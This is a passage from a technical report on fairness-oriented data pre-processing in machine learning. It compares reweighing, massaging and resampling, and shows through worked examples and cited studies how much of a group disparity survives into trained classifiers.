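The same thing happens in a larger file when a combination has far fewer records than expected. If 200 records are expected under independence but the file contains 10, each gets a weight of 20, so one wrong label among them counts as 20. The number of records in each combination is therefore worth checking as well as the overall effective sample size.

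### Several sensitive attributes at once

One could apply the formula to groups defined by both sex and ethnicity. If every combination of group and label occurs, each of the four groups then has the same weighted positive rate, and the discrimination scores for sex and for ethnicity are both zero. With ten applicants this fails:

| Group | Positive records | Weight | Negative records | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
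| Native men | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | – |
| Non-native men | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Native women | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Non-native women | 0 | – | 2 | 0.4 |

The data contain no rejected native men and no hired non-native women, and reweighing cannot add them. The weighted positive rate therefore stays at 100% for native men and 0% for non-native women. The score for sex falls only from 40% to 32%, whereas weights based on sex alone would have brought it to zero.

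Larger files help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five sensitive attributes with two values each define 32 groups and require 64 weights. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) reports that dividing COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, by several attributes leaves some groups with very few records. Duplicating records from rare groups made the predicted rates more even across ages, but disparities remained among the youngest and oldest people, probably because there were too few records to learn from.

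AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, takes one list of groups to treat as deprived and another to treat as favoured, and merges the groups in each list. Merging small groups avoids empty combinations, but the weights then equalise only the merged groups, so gaps between the original groups within each can remain.

### Uniform and preferential sampling

Some learners cannot use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders change the number of copies of each record instead. They illustrate this with 40 records, 20 from each group:

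| Combination | Records before | Weight | Records after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived, + | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Deprived, − | 12 | 0.83 | 10 |
| Favoured, + | 12 | 0.83 | 10 |
| Favoured, − | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |

Resampling reduces the discrimination score from 60% − 40% = 20% to zero. Each group's new size is its old size multiplied by its reweighing weight. The two sampling methods differ in which records they copy or drop.

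Uniform sampling draws the required number of records at random from each combination, with replacement, so it can draw the same record more than once. Ten draws from the eight positive records in the deprived group will miss about two of them on average, even though sampling enlarges that combination. Across all four combinations, the new data will omit about 14 of the 40 original records. Kamiran and Calders also describe the method more loosely, as duplicating or skipping records at random, which would omit only four. Either way, the selected records change from one run to the next.

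Preferential sampling uses a ranker, as massaging does, on the idea that discrimination is most likely to have affected the records near the decision boundary. It changes each combination as follows:

- Deprived, +: duplicate the records with the lowest scores.
- Deprived, −: delete the records with the highest scores.
- Favoured, +: delete the records with the lowest scores.
- Favoured, −: duplicate the records with the highest scores.

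After duplicating a record, the method moves it and its copy to the bottom of the list, so it duplicates every other record in the combination before duplicating that one again. In the example, two records change in each combination. On Census Income, where each high-earning woman's record has a weight of 2.19, all of these records would appear at least twice, and the roughly 336 with the lowest scores would appear three times.

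This follows the description in the paper's text. Line 13 of the printed algorithm appears to contain a misprint, because it uses the deprived group's weight where the favoured group's belongs. In the example, following that line literally would give the favoured group 18 negative records instead of 10, and its positive rate would fall to 36%, compared with 50% in the deprived group.

With the same ranker, preferential sampling deletes the same records that massaging would relabel, which among the job applicants are again 7 and 4. It then duplicates applicant 8, the hired woman with the lower score, and applicant 5, the only rejected man. The employer gave all the remaining labels, but every native in the new data is hired and every non-native is rejected, just as after massaging.

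Uniform sampling keeps the mix of other attributes within each combination the same on average, so it can serve as a random approximation to reweighing. Preferential sampling changes that mix on purpose. It keeps only the rejected women with the lowest scores, so rejected and hired women differ more clearly than in the original records.

### When weighting and resampling train different models

With unlimited data, weighting and random resampling lead to the same best model. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (2024) proves this for resampling that deletes records. The expected loss is a sum with one term for each combination of group and label, and each term is the average loss in that combination times its share of the data. Weighting multiplies the terms by weights, while resampling changes the shares. If both methods produce the same terms, the total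 loss is the same, and so is the model that minimizes it.

The two methods can differ in how training reaches that model. Neural networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which takes one record or a small batch at a time and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss on it. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that weighting can make these steps much more erratic. Resampling makes a rare record come up more often and cause steps of ordinary size, while a weighted rare record still comes up rarely and causes a very large step when it does.

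Their example has one adjustable number, θ, and a loss with two low points, at −1 and 1. The point at 1 is lower, but only records from the second group move θ towards it. This group makes up 60% of the population but 10% of the data, so each of its records gets a weight of 6. The learning rate, which scales the steps, is 0.5. With weighting, nine steps in ten near θ = 1 leave θ unchanged, and the tenth moves it to the other side of 1, twice as far away. The squared distance grows by 30% per step on average, and θ ends up at −1, the worse solution. With resampling, six steps in ten halve the distance, and the squared distance shrinks by 45% per step on average. By the stability conditions of An and colleagues, weighting needs a learning rate of at most 1/3 here, while resampling works up to 2.

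They also trained a small neural network to predict which of a bank's customers would take out a deposit, on data with about eight refusals for every acceptance. The average AUC over ten runs was 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with weighting and 0.952 with resampling.

Reweighing rarely produces such large weights. If all records cause steps of similar size before weighting, weighting multiplies the average squared step by the number of records divided by the effective sample size. This factor is about 3.8 in the example with θ and 1.07 on Census Income. The choice between the methods should therefore matter little for training on Census Income, and more when small crossed groups have extreme weights.

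Resampling also has a disadvantage. The model sees the same few records repeatedly, which can make it overfit, meaning that it fits the training examples at the expense of new ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, compared resampling and weighting on translation from English, pairing languages that had tens of millions of example sentences with Romanian, which had 600,000. They proved that the two methods are equivalent when each training step uses all the data, and that weighting makes the steps more variable when each uses only part of it. In their experiments, resampling learned faster but was more prone to overfitting. Given enough training, both methods reached the same loss on new sentences.

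A larger difference appears in networks flexible enough to fit every training label. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with weights as uneven as 256 to 1. The weights affected the networks' decisions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, there are no errors left to trade off, so the weights hardly matter. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a mathematical account of this fading effect.

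Deleting images of one animal did change the decisions of Byrd and Lipton's networks. Byrd and Lipton suggest that the final model may depend only on where the training examples lie, not on how many lie in each place. If so, exact copies would have as little lasting effect as weights, and only the deletions in preferential sampling would make a difference.

Deletion also throws away information. If a class makes up 10% of the data, cutting the other class down to its size discards 80% of all records. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses networks in which only the last layer is retrained. It finds that deleting records leads to much higher error than weighting when data are scarce relative to the size of the model, but that the two methods give the same results when data are plentiful. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites an earlier finding that deletion works in very flexible models where weighting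 fails, but also reports that both are competitive on common benchmarks. Which method works better depends on the size of the weights, the amount of data and how closely the model fits the training labels.

### Numerical outcomes and attributes

Kamiran and Calders leave for future work the problem of making university admissions independent of parents' income. The weight formula cannot handle a numeric attribute like income directly. If every income and every outcome, such as an exam mark, occurs only once among N records, each record gets the same weight, (1/N) × (1/N) / (1/N) = 1/N, so the weights change nothing.

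Sorting the values into bands would help, but someone would have to choose the boundaries. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, replace the shares with densities, which measure how crowded the data are around a value. For a sensitive attribute a and an outcome y, the weight is

W(a,y) = ρ(a) × ρ(y) / ρ(a,y)

where ρ is an estimated density. One version of the method counts the records within a fixed distance of each point. The other places a small bell-shaped curve on every record and adds up the curves. A record gets a large weight if its attribute and its outcome are each common but rarely occur together. With two groups and two labels, the method gave the same results as ordinary reweighing.

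Xi and Yu tested it by using linear regression to predict each community's crime rate in the Communities and Crimes dataset, with the percentage of Black residents as the sensitive attribute. They measured how much the prediction reveals about that percentage beyond what the true crime rate reveals, with zero as the ideal. The measure fell from 0.205 to 0.011 with the counting version and 0.013 with the curves. Three earlier methods, none designed for this goal, reached between 0.048 and 0.077. The model explained about 53% of the variation in crime rates, down from 63%.

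The method can also handle several numerical attributes together. Using the curves with the percentages of Black, White and Asian residents lowered the measure from 0.201 to 0.022 for the Black percentage and from 0.274 to 0.022 for the White percentage, and left it at 0.002 for the Asian percentage. The explained variation fell further, from 64% to 49%. Sparse data remain a problem with densities, because a weight still rests on few records wherever the joint density is low. The results also depend on the chosen distance or curve width.

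Xi and Yu aim for separation, the numerical counterpart of equal error rates. Separation requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute among cases with the same true outcome. They prove that their weights achieve this on the training data if the other attributes reveal nothing about the sensitive attribute once the outcome is known. Real data often violate this condition. In Census Income, "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex at any income. Among the rejected job applicants, job type reveals sex completely because all three women applied in education and the one man applied in healthcare.

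## What balanced data do to the model's decisions

Massaging and reweighing both bring the discrimination score of the training data to zero, yet a classifier trained on those data can still accept one group more often than the other. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, worked out how the two scores are related. A group's share of positive predictions equals its share of positive labels, plus its false positives, minus its false negatives, all counted as shares of the whole group. Subtracting one group from the other gives

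score of predictions = score of labels + (FP − FN in the favoured group) − (FP − FN in the deprived group)

The predictions' score is the labels' score plus a term that Zhang and his co-authors call the error bias. When the labels' score is zero, the predictions' score equals the error bias.

After massaging by sex, all six natives among the ten job applicants have positive labels and all four non-natives have negative ones. By these labels, the rule "reject everyone who applied for a job in education and hire everyone else" wrongly accepts applicants 4 and 5, who are men, and wrongly rejects applicant 7, a woman. The error bias is 2/5 + 1/5 = 60%, which is also the rule's discrimination score. The rule "hire the natives" makes no errors on the massaged labels, so its score is zero. Rules rarely fit real data without errors, and ordinary training does not ensure that the errors balance between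 the groups.

For predictions about new people, Zhang and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow, and require that the method change only the labels. New applicants come from the original population, so a model that is even-handed on an altered population may not be even-handed on them. Massaging meets this condition, but reweighing doesn't, because the weights change the mix of attributes within each group. For example, three of the five women in the table applied in education, but they carry only 40% of the women's total weight.

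A classifier that reproduces all ten original labels accepts 60% of each group on the weighted data, so its score is zero. On the ten actual applicants, however, it accepts four men and two women, so its score is 40%.

### The gap that reweighing leaves

Reweighing gives the same weight to every record with the same group and label, so the mix of attributes within each combination of group and label doesn't change. The two hired women, one with a job in healthcare and one on the board, still count equally. A group's true positive rate is calculated only from its positive records and its false positive rate only from its negative records, so the weights cancel out. Any given classifier therefore has the same values for both rates in each group on the weighted data as on the unweighted data.

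The weights do change the base rates. A group's acceptance rate depends on both:

acceptance rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Suppose that both groups have true positive rate t and false positive rate f. On the weighted data the base rates are equal, so the acceptance rates are equal too. On the real data the base rates still differ, and subtracting one acceptance rate from the other leaves

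acceptance gap = (t − f) × (favoured group's base rate − deprived group's base rate)

Suppose the classifier has a true positive rate of t = 0.8 and a false positive rate of f = 0.1 in both groups, and the base rates are 50% for the favoured group and 30% for the deprived group. It then accepts 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% of the favoured group and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of the deprived group. The gap is 20 points in the labels and 14 points in the classifier's decisions.

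A better classifier keeps more of the gap, from none of it when the classifier guesses (t = f) to all of it when the classifier is perfect (t = 1, f = 0). To accept 45% of the deprived group as well, the classifier in the example would have to make more errors on that group. If its true positive rate stayed at 0.8, it would have to accept 30% of the group's negative cases instead of 10%.

The error rates need not be equal for a gap to remain. Suppose only that the classifier accepts the same share of each group on the weighted data. If b is the overall base rate, and the subscripts F and D stand for the favoured and deprived groups, the gap on the real data is

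(t_F − f_F) × (b_F − b) + (t_D − f_D) × (b − b_D)

Both terms are positive whenever the classifier does better than guessing in each group. A trained model's score on the weighted data may not be exactly zero, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the remaining gap.

In the simulations of Ionescu and colleagues, the acceptance gap after reweighing fits well with the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In one setting, with base rates of 13.5% and 10%, reweighing lowered the acceptance gap of a logistic regression from 4.1 points to 2.1. Their figures imply a true positive rate of roughly 0.63 and a false positive rate of roughly 0.03. The difference between these rates, 0.60, times the 3.5-point difference in base rates is 2.1 points.

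### Where the shift in log-odds comes from

The shift in log-odds that Ionescu and colleagues describe follows directly from the weights. Consider everyone in group s who has the same attributes x. Weighting multiplies the positive records among them by W(s,+) and the negative records by W(s,−), so it multiplies their odds of a positive label by W(s,+) / W(s,−). Each weight is the overall rate of a label divided by its rate within the group, which gives

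W(s,+) / W(s,−) = overall odds of a positive label / group's odds of a positive label

The attributes x have dropped out, so the factor is the same for everyone in the group. Its logarithm is the shift: the log-odds of the overall positive rate minus the log-odds of the group's positive rate. The weights of the job applicants confirm this:

| Group | Overall odds | Group's odds | Factor from the odds | Factor from the weights | Shift in log-odds |
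|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6/4 | 2/3 | 2.25 | 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25 | +0.81 |
| Men | 6/4 | 4/1 | 0.375 | 0.75 / 2 = 0.375 | −0.98 |

These factors are the exact inverses of the ones naive Bayes learned from the unweighted table, where being a woman multiplied the odds by 0.44 and being a man by 2.67.

The shift always holds for the odds in the weighted data, but a fitted logistic regression reproduces it exactly only under the conditions that Ionescu and colleagues give. The sample must be large, because otherwise chance affects the fitted coefficients. The model must have the right form, because a model that can't match the true odds can only approximate them, and the weights change which approximation fits best. The fit must not penalize the coefficients, because a penalty pulls the group's coefficient towards zero, and the shift has to appear in that coefficient. The model must also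 include group membership. Without it, a man and a woman with the same attributes get the same score, so the model can't raise hers and lower his.

Even an exact shift does not usually make the groups' average scores equal. Suppose the deprived group's base rate is 30% and the overall rate is 40%. If the attributes are useless for prediction, everyone in the group scores 30% and the shift raises every score to 40%. If the attributes predict every outcome perfectly, the scores are 0% or 100%, which no finite shift in log-odds can change, so the average stays at 30%. Most real data lie between these extremes, so reweighing closes part of the gap.

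### Weights for equal error rates

The remaining gap is a failure under demographic parity, but we should expect a gap from a model with equal error rates when base rates differ. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, asked which weights lead to equal error rates, assuming the labels are correct.

Their argument is easiest to follow for a logistic regression with a separate constant for each group. Training sets each constant so that the weighted errors in the group add up to zero. Let c₁ be the average score of the group's positive cases and c₀ the average score of its negative cases. Then

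weight of positives × (1 − c₁) = weight of negatives × c₀

The ratio of positive to negative weight in each group equals c₀ / (1 − c₁), so if c₁ and c₀ are the same in every group, the ratio must be too. Equal error rates, measured by average scores, therefore require equal ratios. In the unweighted table the ratio is 2:3 for women and 4:1 for men, so such a model can't have equal error rates by this measure. Reweighing makes the ratio 3:2 in both groups, which meets this requirement.

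The condition is not sufficient, because different pairs of c₁ and c₀ can give the same ratio. Yu and colleagues get a partial guarantee by making the ratio 1:1. The equation then becomes c₁ + c₀ = 1 in every group, so the sum of the two averages is equal across groups. The averages themselves may still differ: one group could have 0.8 and 0.2 while another has 0.7 and 0.3. FairBalance, the method they built on this result, uses the weight

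W(s,c) = size of group s / number of records in group s with label c

For the job applicants, the weights are 2.5 for each hired woman, 1.67 for each rejected woman, 1.25 for each hired man and 5 for the one rejected man. Women and men then each have a total weight of 5 for hired applicants and 5 for rejected applicants.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets, using logistic regression and 30 random splits of each dataset into training and test records. On Census Income and COMPAS, they divided the records into four groups by sex and race. The table below gives medians on the test records. The gap in true positive rates is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. The average odds gap is half the difference between the highest and lowest groups' sums of true and false positive rates.

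| Dataset | Weights | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Average odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | None | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| | Reweighing | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| | FairBalance | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | None | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| | Reweighing | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| | FairBalance | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

FairBalance looks better on both, but the results across all eight datasets are mixed. When Yu and colleagues used average scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, FairBalance was in the top rank for the average odds gap on all eight datasets, and reweighing was on six. For the gap in true positive rates, reweighing was in the top rank on six datasets and FairBalance on four.

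FairBalance also gives positive labels half the total weight. Only 24% of the labels in Census Income are positive, so this pushes the model towards accepting more people. The shift probably explains most of the loss in accuracy. It also conflicts with Kamiran and Calders' requirement that the share of positive predictions stay close to the share in the records, so a bank with a fixed sum to lend would have to raise the cut-off afterwards.

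### Equal averages after massaging

Massaging changes labels but not attributes, so women and men each keep their original mix of attributes. This allows a stronger argument than for reweighing. A model is calibrated within a group if the share of positive labels among members with a given score equals that score, so that 70% of women with a score of 70% have positive labels. The group's average score then equals its share of positive labels. Massaging makes that share the same for women and men, so a model calibrated within both groups on the massaged labels has the same average score for each. New applicants from the same population have the same mix of attributes, so the averages should stay equal for them, apart from sampling error.

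A model calibrated on reweighed data also has equal average scores, but only when one averages with the weights. New applicants arrive without weights.

Decisions, however, depend on whether each score passes a threshold, and equal averages do not ensure that equal numbers pass. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and that the only attribute is whether an application is strong or weak. A strong applicant of either sex has had an 80% chance of a positive label and a weak one a 20% chance, but more of the men are strong. The labels have a discrimination score of 50% − 32% = 18%, so massaging changes nine pairs:

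| | Strong women | Weak women | Strong men | Weak men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Positive labels before | 16 | 16 | 40 | 10 |
| Positive labels after | 20 | 21 | 40 | 1 |
| Share positive after | 100% | 26% | 80% | 2% |

Each group now has 41 positive labels. A calibrated model given each applicant's sex uses the shares in the last row as its scores, which average 41% for both sexes. With a threshold of 50%, it accepts the strong applicants and rejects the weak ones, so it accepts 20% of the women and 50% of the men, a gap of 30 points. A model trained on the original labels would have made the same decisions.

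In this example, massaging removed the whole gap in the labels without changing any of the model's decisions. It promoted the four strong women who had been rejected, but the model already accepted strong women. The other five promotions went to weak women and raised their score only from 20% to 26%, still below the threshold. All nine demotions went to weak men, whom the model already rejected. The example is extreme because it has only two kinds of applicant. When scores are more finely graded, massaging can concentrate promotions on a narrower band of women and lift them over the threshold.

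If the sensitive attribute is left out, even the groups' average scores are no longer equal. Without sex as an input, the model has to give all strong applicants one score and all weak applicants another, in the example 60/70 = 86% and 22/130 = 17%. The model is still calibrated for the applicants as a whole, but its average score is 31% for women and 51% for men. This problem affects the use Kamiran and Calders intended, since they want a final classifier that doesn't need the sensitive attribute. On Census Income, however, they got very similar results with and without sex at prediction time, presumably because "husband" and "wife" carry largely the same information.

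Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gap survives massaging. They fitted a causal model to Census Income, after reducing every attribute to two values, and used it to simulate a population with a discrimination score of 13%. They then drew training sets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 records, massaged them and trained decision trees. The average results over 100 repetitions were:

| Training records | Score of massaged labels | Score of the tree's predictions | Score after random flips |
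|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 6.1% | 1.3% |

Trees trained on the original labels had a gap of 13% to 14%, so massaging removed about half of it. Using twenty times as much data made little difference, which suggests that the remaining gap came from the error bias rather than chance. Attributes with only two values produce coarse scores, as in the example above, which may also have contributed.

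The last column shows the results after Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped some of the tree's predictions, with a separate probability for each group, until the error bias was small. This repair works, but it uses the sensitive attribute at prediction time. When they applied it after a method that edits the attributes instead of the labels, a gap of 9 to 11 points remained, as their condition about changing only labels would suggest. They did not test reweighing.

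### Which biases weights can undo

So far, this report has measured success by the model's score on people like those in the records. Favier and colleagues instead ask whether a method recovers the probabilities of a fair world after a biased process has distorted them. In the case most relevant here, both groups have the same base rate in that world. They assume that the bias depends only on a person's group and true label.

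Under selection bias, let k₊ be the chance that a record with a positive label stays in the data and k₋ the chance for a negative one, both within a single group. Among people with the same attributes, the bias multiplies the number of positives by k₊ and the number of negatives by k₋. The odds in the data are therefore

recorded odds = (k₊ / k₋) × true odds

The factor is the same for everyone in the group. Reweighing also multiplies a group's odds by a constant, so it can reverse the damage. It does so exactly if the data have the same overall share of positives as the fair world. If the shares differ, everyone's odds are wrong by the same factor, which keeps the candidates in the correct order but moves the cut-off.

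Label bias works differently. Let r be the chance that a true positive keeps its label and q the chance that a true negative becomes positive. Then

recorded probability = r × true probability + q × (1 − true probability)

This is a straight-line relation between probabilities, and a constant factor on the odds can't reverse it in general.

A small example shows the difference. Half of a group of women have an 80% chance of a positive label in the fair world, and half have a 20% chance. The women make up a small part of the data, and the men's base rate is 50% both in the data and in the fair world. The bias either removes half of the women's positive records or relabels half of them as negative:

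| True chance | Half the positives missing | After reweighing | Half the positives relabelled | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 10% | 25% |

When records are missing, doubling the odds restores both chances. When labels are wrong, restoring the 80% chance requires multiplying the odds by 6, and restoring the 20% chance requires multiplying them by 2.25. Reweighing multiplies both odds by 3, so it restores neither chance.

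With a threshold at 50%, though, the decisions after reweighing are correct under either bias. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves a more general version of this. It assumes that the groups have equal base rates, that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of each, and that its errors are equally likely everywhere. Under these assumptions, weights that give both groups the same ratio of positives to negatives lead to the best classifier, whether the deprived group's positives are missing or mislabelled. So these weights can correct the decisions under label bias even though they don't correct the probabilities. The result depends heavily on the assumption about errors, which allows only two levels of probability. With a full range of levels, some people near the threshold would end up on the wrong side.

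The guarantee fails when both kinds of bias occur together. Take an example from Blum and Stangl, worked out here for 800 women, of whom 200 are qualified, the same 25% rate as among men. Two thirds of the unqualified women are missing from the data, which leaves 200, and half of the qualified women are wrongly labeled negative. The data then contain 400 women, 100 of them with positive labels. That is still 25%, so the discrimination score is zero, every weight is 1, and massaging would change nothing. Yet on these labels a learner does equally well by accepting all qualified women or by rejecting every woman. If slightly more of the qualified women were mislabeled, it would reject every woman, even after reweighing.

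The type of bias also affects whether a score of zero is the right target. In the example with missing records, half of the women in the fair world have an 80% chance of a positive label. Because more of them are positive, they lose more records than the other women and make up only 40% of the women in the data. A model that accepts everyone with an 80% chance is fair in the fair world, where it accepts half of the women and half of the men. On the biased data, it accepts 40% of the women and 50% of the men. Favier and colleagues prove that such a gap must appear, at least in the average scores, when selection bias works against one group and either favours the other or leaves it unaffected, as long as the attributes help to predict the label. Reducing the score on the biased data to zero would then favour the deprived group in the fair world. Label bias does not cause this problem, because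 it removes no one from the data and does not change their attributes.

Whether the gap that reweighing leaves is real therefore depends on who applies in future. If future applicants resemble the people in the records, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the 14-point gap in the earlier example is a real difference in acceptance rates. If the records left out successful members of the deprived group and future applicants will include such people, the gap comes from the incomplete records and will disappear when the model is used.

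Data can sometimes rule out one of these explanations. Favier and colleagues describe a dataset in which men with a doctorate always have a positive label and men with only a bachelor's degree never do. Random relabelling would have given some men with doctorates negative labels and some men with only bachelor's degrees positive ones, so the men's labels must be correct, and their true base rate is the recorded 71%. Among women, 27% have positive labels overall, as do 67% of those with a doctorate. Even if every woman with a doctorate deserved a positive label, label bias could have turned only a third of the women's true positives into negatives, so their true rate would be at most 41%. Label bias therefore can't explain the dataset if men and women had equal base rates. The test needs accurate probabilities for every combination of attributes, which few real datasets can provide.

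In simulations with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, Favier and colleagues found that reweighing did worse than this theory predicts, even under selection bias. They have no firm explanation but suspect that random forests respond less to weights than other models do.

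## Which learners respond to changed data

Massaging, reweighing and resampling change only the training data, so an organisation can keep its learner and needn't ask applicants for the sensitive attribute when it uses the classifier. Kamiran and Calders conclude that one can combine the methods with any classifier. They tested naive Bayes, a decision tree and nearest-neighbour classifiers with one, three and seven neighbours, using data from five versions of the methods for each. They got similar results with other learners, such as AdaBoost, which trains many simple models in sequence.

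They add that the methods have more effect on unstable learners, whose output changes a lot when the training data change a little. "Any classifier" therefore means that every learner can train on the altered data, though the correction affects some learners more than others.

### From one neighbour to nineteen

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new person the majority label of the k most similar records. Raising k makes the classifier more stable without changing anything else about it, so Kamiran and Calders used it for a controlled experiment. They massaged the data with naive Bayes as the ranker, then trained classifiers with every odd k from 1 to 19. The discrimination score and accuracy both rose with k, but only slightly. All scores were between −0.5% and 4%, and all accuracies were between 79.8% and 81.8%.

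The earlier example of strong and weak applicants helps explain the result. After massaging, 100% of the strong women, 26% of the weak women, 80% of the strong men and 2% of the weak men had positive labels, so the overall share was 41% for each sex. Suppose a large dataset has the same shares, and each new applicant's neighbours are a random sample of people of the same sex and strength. If the classifier uses one neighbour, an applicant's chance of acceptance equals the share of positive labels in that group. The classifier therefore accepts 41% of the women and 41% of the men, and the whole correction carries over to its predictions.

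With more neighbours, the majority vote suppresses the less common label. A weak woman's chance of acceptance falls from 26% with one neighbour to 17% with three. With nineteen it is only 1%, because at least ten of her neighbours must have positive labels. The table shows the resulting gap between men and women, and the accuracy on new applicants whose labels follow the original pattern:

| Neighbours | Gap in acceptance | Accuracy |
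|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 70% |
| 3 | 11 points | 74% |
| 7 | 22 points | 78% |
| 19 | 29 points | 80% |

The example exaggerates the effect because it has only two kinds of applicant and the classifier knows each applicant's sex, but both columns rise with k, as they did in the experiment. The vote improves accuracy by removing chance variation in the labels, but it also removes many of massaging's changes, whereas a learner that reproduces those changes also reproduces mistakes in the labels.

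A decision tree is unstable because it sorts people into small final groups, or leaves, and gives each leaf its majority label. A few changed labels can reverse the decision for a whole leaf, or change an early split and everything below it. Naive Bayes adds up counts over the whole dataset, so each label has little effect on its predictions. In the experiments, massaging lowered both discrimination and accuracy more with decision trees than with naive Bayes.

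But stability doesn't fully explain the differences between types of learner. On Census Income, preferential sampling left a seven-neighbour classifier with a discrimination score of 0.11% and a decision tree with 3.32%. Only the tree could use sex in its predictions, but that makes little difference on this dataset.

### Labels and weights affect different learners

A one-neighbour classifier predicts the label of the nearest training record, so it follows every label that massaging changes but ignores the weights that reweighing assigns. Duplicating a record also has no effect, but deleting one does. Weights begin to matter with three neighbours. In the table of job applicants, a hired woman has a weight of 1.5 and a rejected woman 0.67, so one hired woman outvotes two rejected women among the three neighbours.

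The same problem affects a decision tree that keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one label. Weights may change which splits the tree uses, but a leaf whose training examples all have the same label will predict that label whatever their weights. Practical trees usually stop splitting earlier, so their leaves contain both labels and the weights can change which one a leaf predicts.

Ionescu and colleagues compared how strongly different learners respond to reweighing in their simulations, where the labels are correct and every learner can use group membership. The table shows how the false negative rate (the share of truly positive cases that a model rejects) changes for a group that makes up a fifth of the data. This group has the lower base rate in one setting (7% against 10%) and the higher one in the other (13.5% against 10%).

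| Learner | Group has the lower base rate | Group has the higher base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −11.2 points | +6.1 points |
| Neural network | −10.9 points | +5.8 points |
| Random forest | −7.5 points | +5.0 points |
| Gradient boosting | −5.4 points | +3.9 points |
| Decision tree | −4.3 points | +4.5 points |

A second logistic regression, with a penalty on large coefficients, gave almost the same results as the first. The tree-based models responded less than the others. This is compatible with Kamiran and Calders' finding that unstable learners respond more, because that finding came mainly from massaging. Ionescu and colleagues also made their decision tree more stable by requiring at least 20 records in each leaf.

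They also give another reason: the tree-based models treated the groups more alike even without weights. A logistic regression gives group membership a coefficient and applies it to everyone. A tree uses group membership only where splitting on it improves the fit enough, so it may ignore a modest difference between groups.

Reweighing can overcorrect when the learner would not have reproduced the gap in the data, because the weights depend only on the data. When the smaller group had the higher base rate, the decision tree trained without weights had a gap in false negative rates of only 0.3 points. Reweighing produced a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. It is worth first training the chosen learner without weights and measuring its gaps.

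### What the toolkits provide

In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, all six learners in these simulations accept a weight for each record. Naive Bayes can use weights too. Some implementations of nearest-neighbour classifiers and other learners can't use weights, so they need resampling instead.

AIF360 includes reweighing but not massaging. Its reweighing function takes a dataset with two possible labels and returns it with new weights, which the user has to pass to a learner that can use them. If the learner doesn't use the weights, reweighing has no effect on the classifier.

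Toolkit documentation gives little help with this step. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked how five toolkits document 20 methods against bias. For reweighing in AIF360, they found that someone with advanced knowledge of the field could work out which models it suits, but they found nothing on which fairness definition it aims for or whether it guarantees anything. They warn of a "portability trap", in which a method that works in one setting fails in another.

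Themis-ML's Relabeller changes the labels in the training data. Changed labels are easier to use with other software because the output is an ordinary column of labels, which every classifier needs. Defrance and colleagues describe the original 2019 Aequitas toolkit as a tool for auditing models, so it can measure the gap that remains after massaging or reweighing.

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* examined 204 GitHub projects that used fairness libraries. Although methods that change the data are convenient, the projects most often used methods that act during training, usually by adding fairness constraints to the model. Discussions about the libraries also suggest that many users don't know how to check whether a method has worked.

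### Why weights fade in large networks

Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting training data fades in networks that fit every training label. A small example with separable data, which a boundary can divide without error, shows how this happens.

Suppose an employer rejected everyone with a test score of 2 or less and hired everyone with a score of 4 or more, and nobody scored in between. A logistic regression predicts the log-odds of hiring as a × (score − b), where b is the decision boundary and a is the steepness. The penalty for a record well on the correct side of the boundary is roughly e^(−m), where m is the predicted log-odds in favour of the correct label. A steeper curve always lowers the total penalty here, so training keeps increasing a.

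As a grows, the records nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. If there is one such record on each side, and the hired applicant's record counts r times as much as the other, the total penalty is approximately

r × e^(−a(4 − b)) + e^(−a(b − 2))

For a given a, this is smallest when

b = 3 − ln(r) / (2a)

Without weights, the boundary is at 3, halfway between the two records. With a weight ratio of 256 to 1, it is at 2.72 when a is 10, 2.94 when a is 50 and 2.97 when a is 100. A weight ratio of r adds a fixed amount, ln(r), to a comparison whose other terms keep growing, so the boundary returns to the midpoint. Copying the hired applicant's record would have the same temporary effect. Removing that record would move the boundary permanently, because the next hired applicant would then be the nearest.

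If a rejected applicant had a score of 5, the data would overlap and no boundary could classify everyone correctly. The value of *a* would then stop growing, and the weights would keep their effect. Simple models trained on Census Income make errors whatever the weights, so the weights keep their effect there too.

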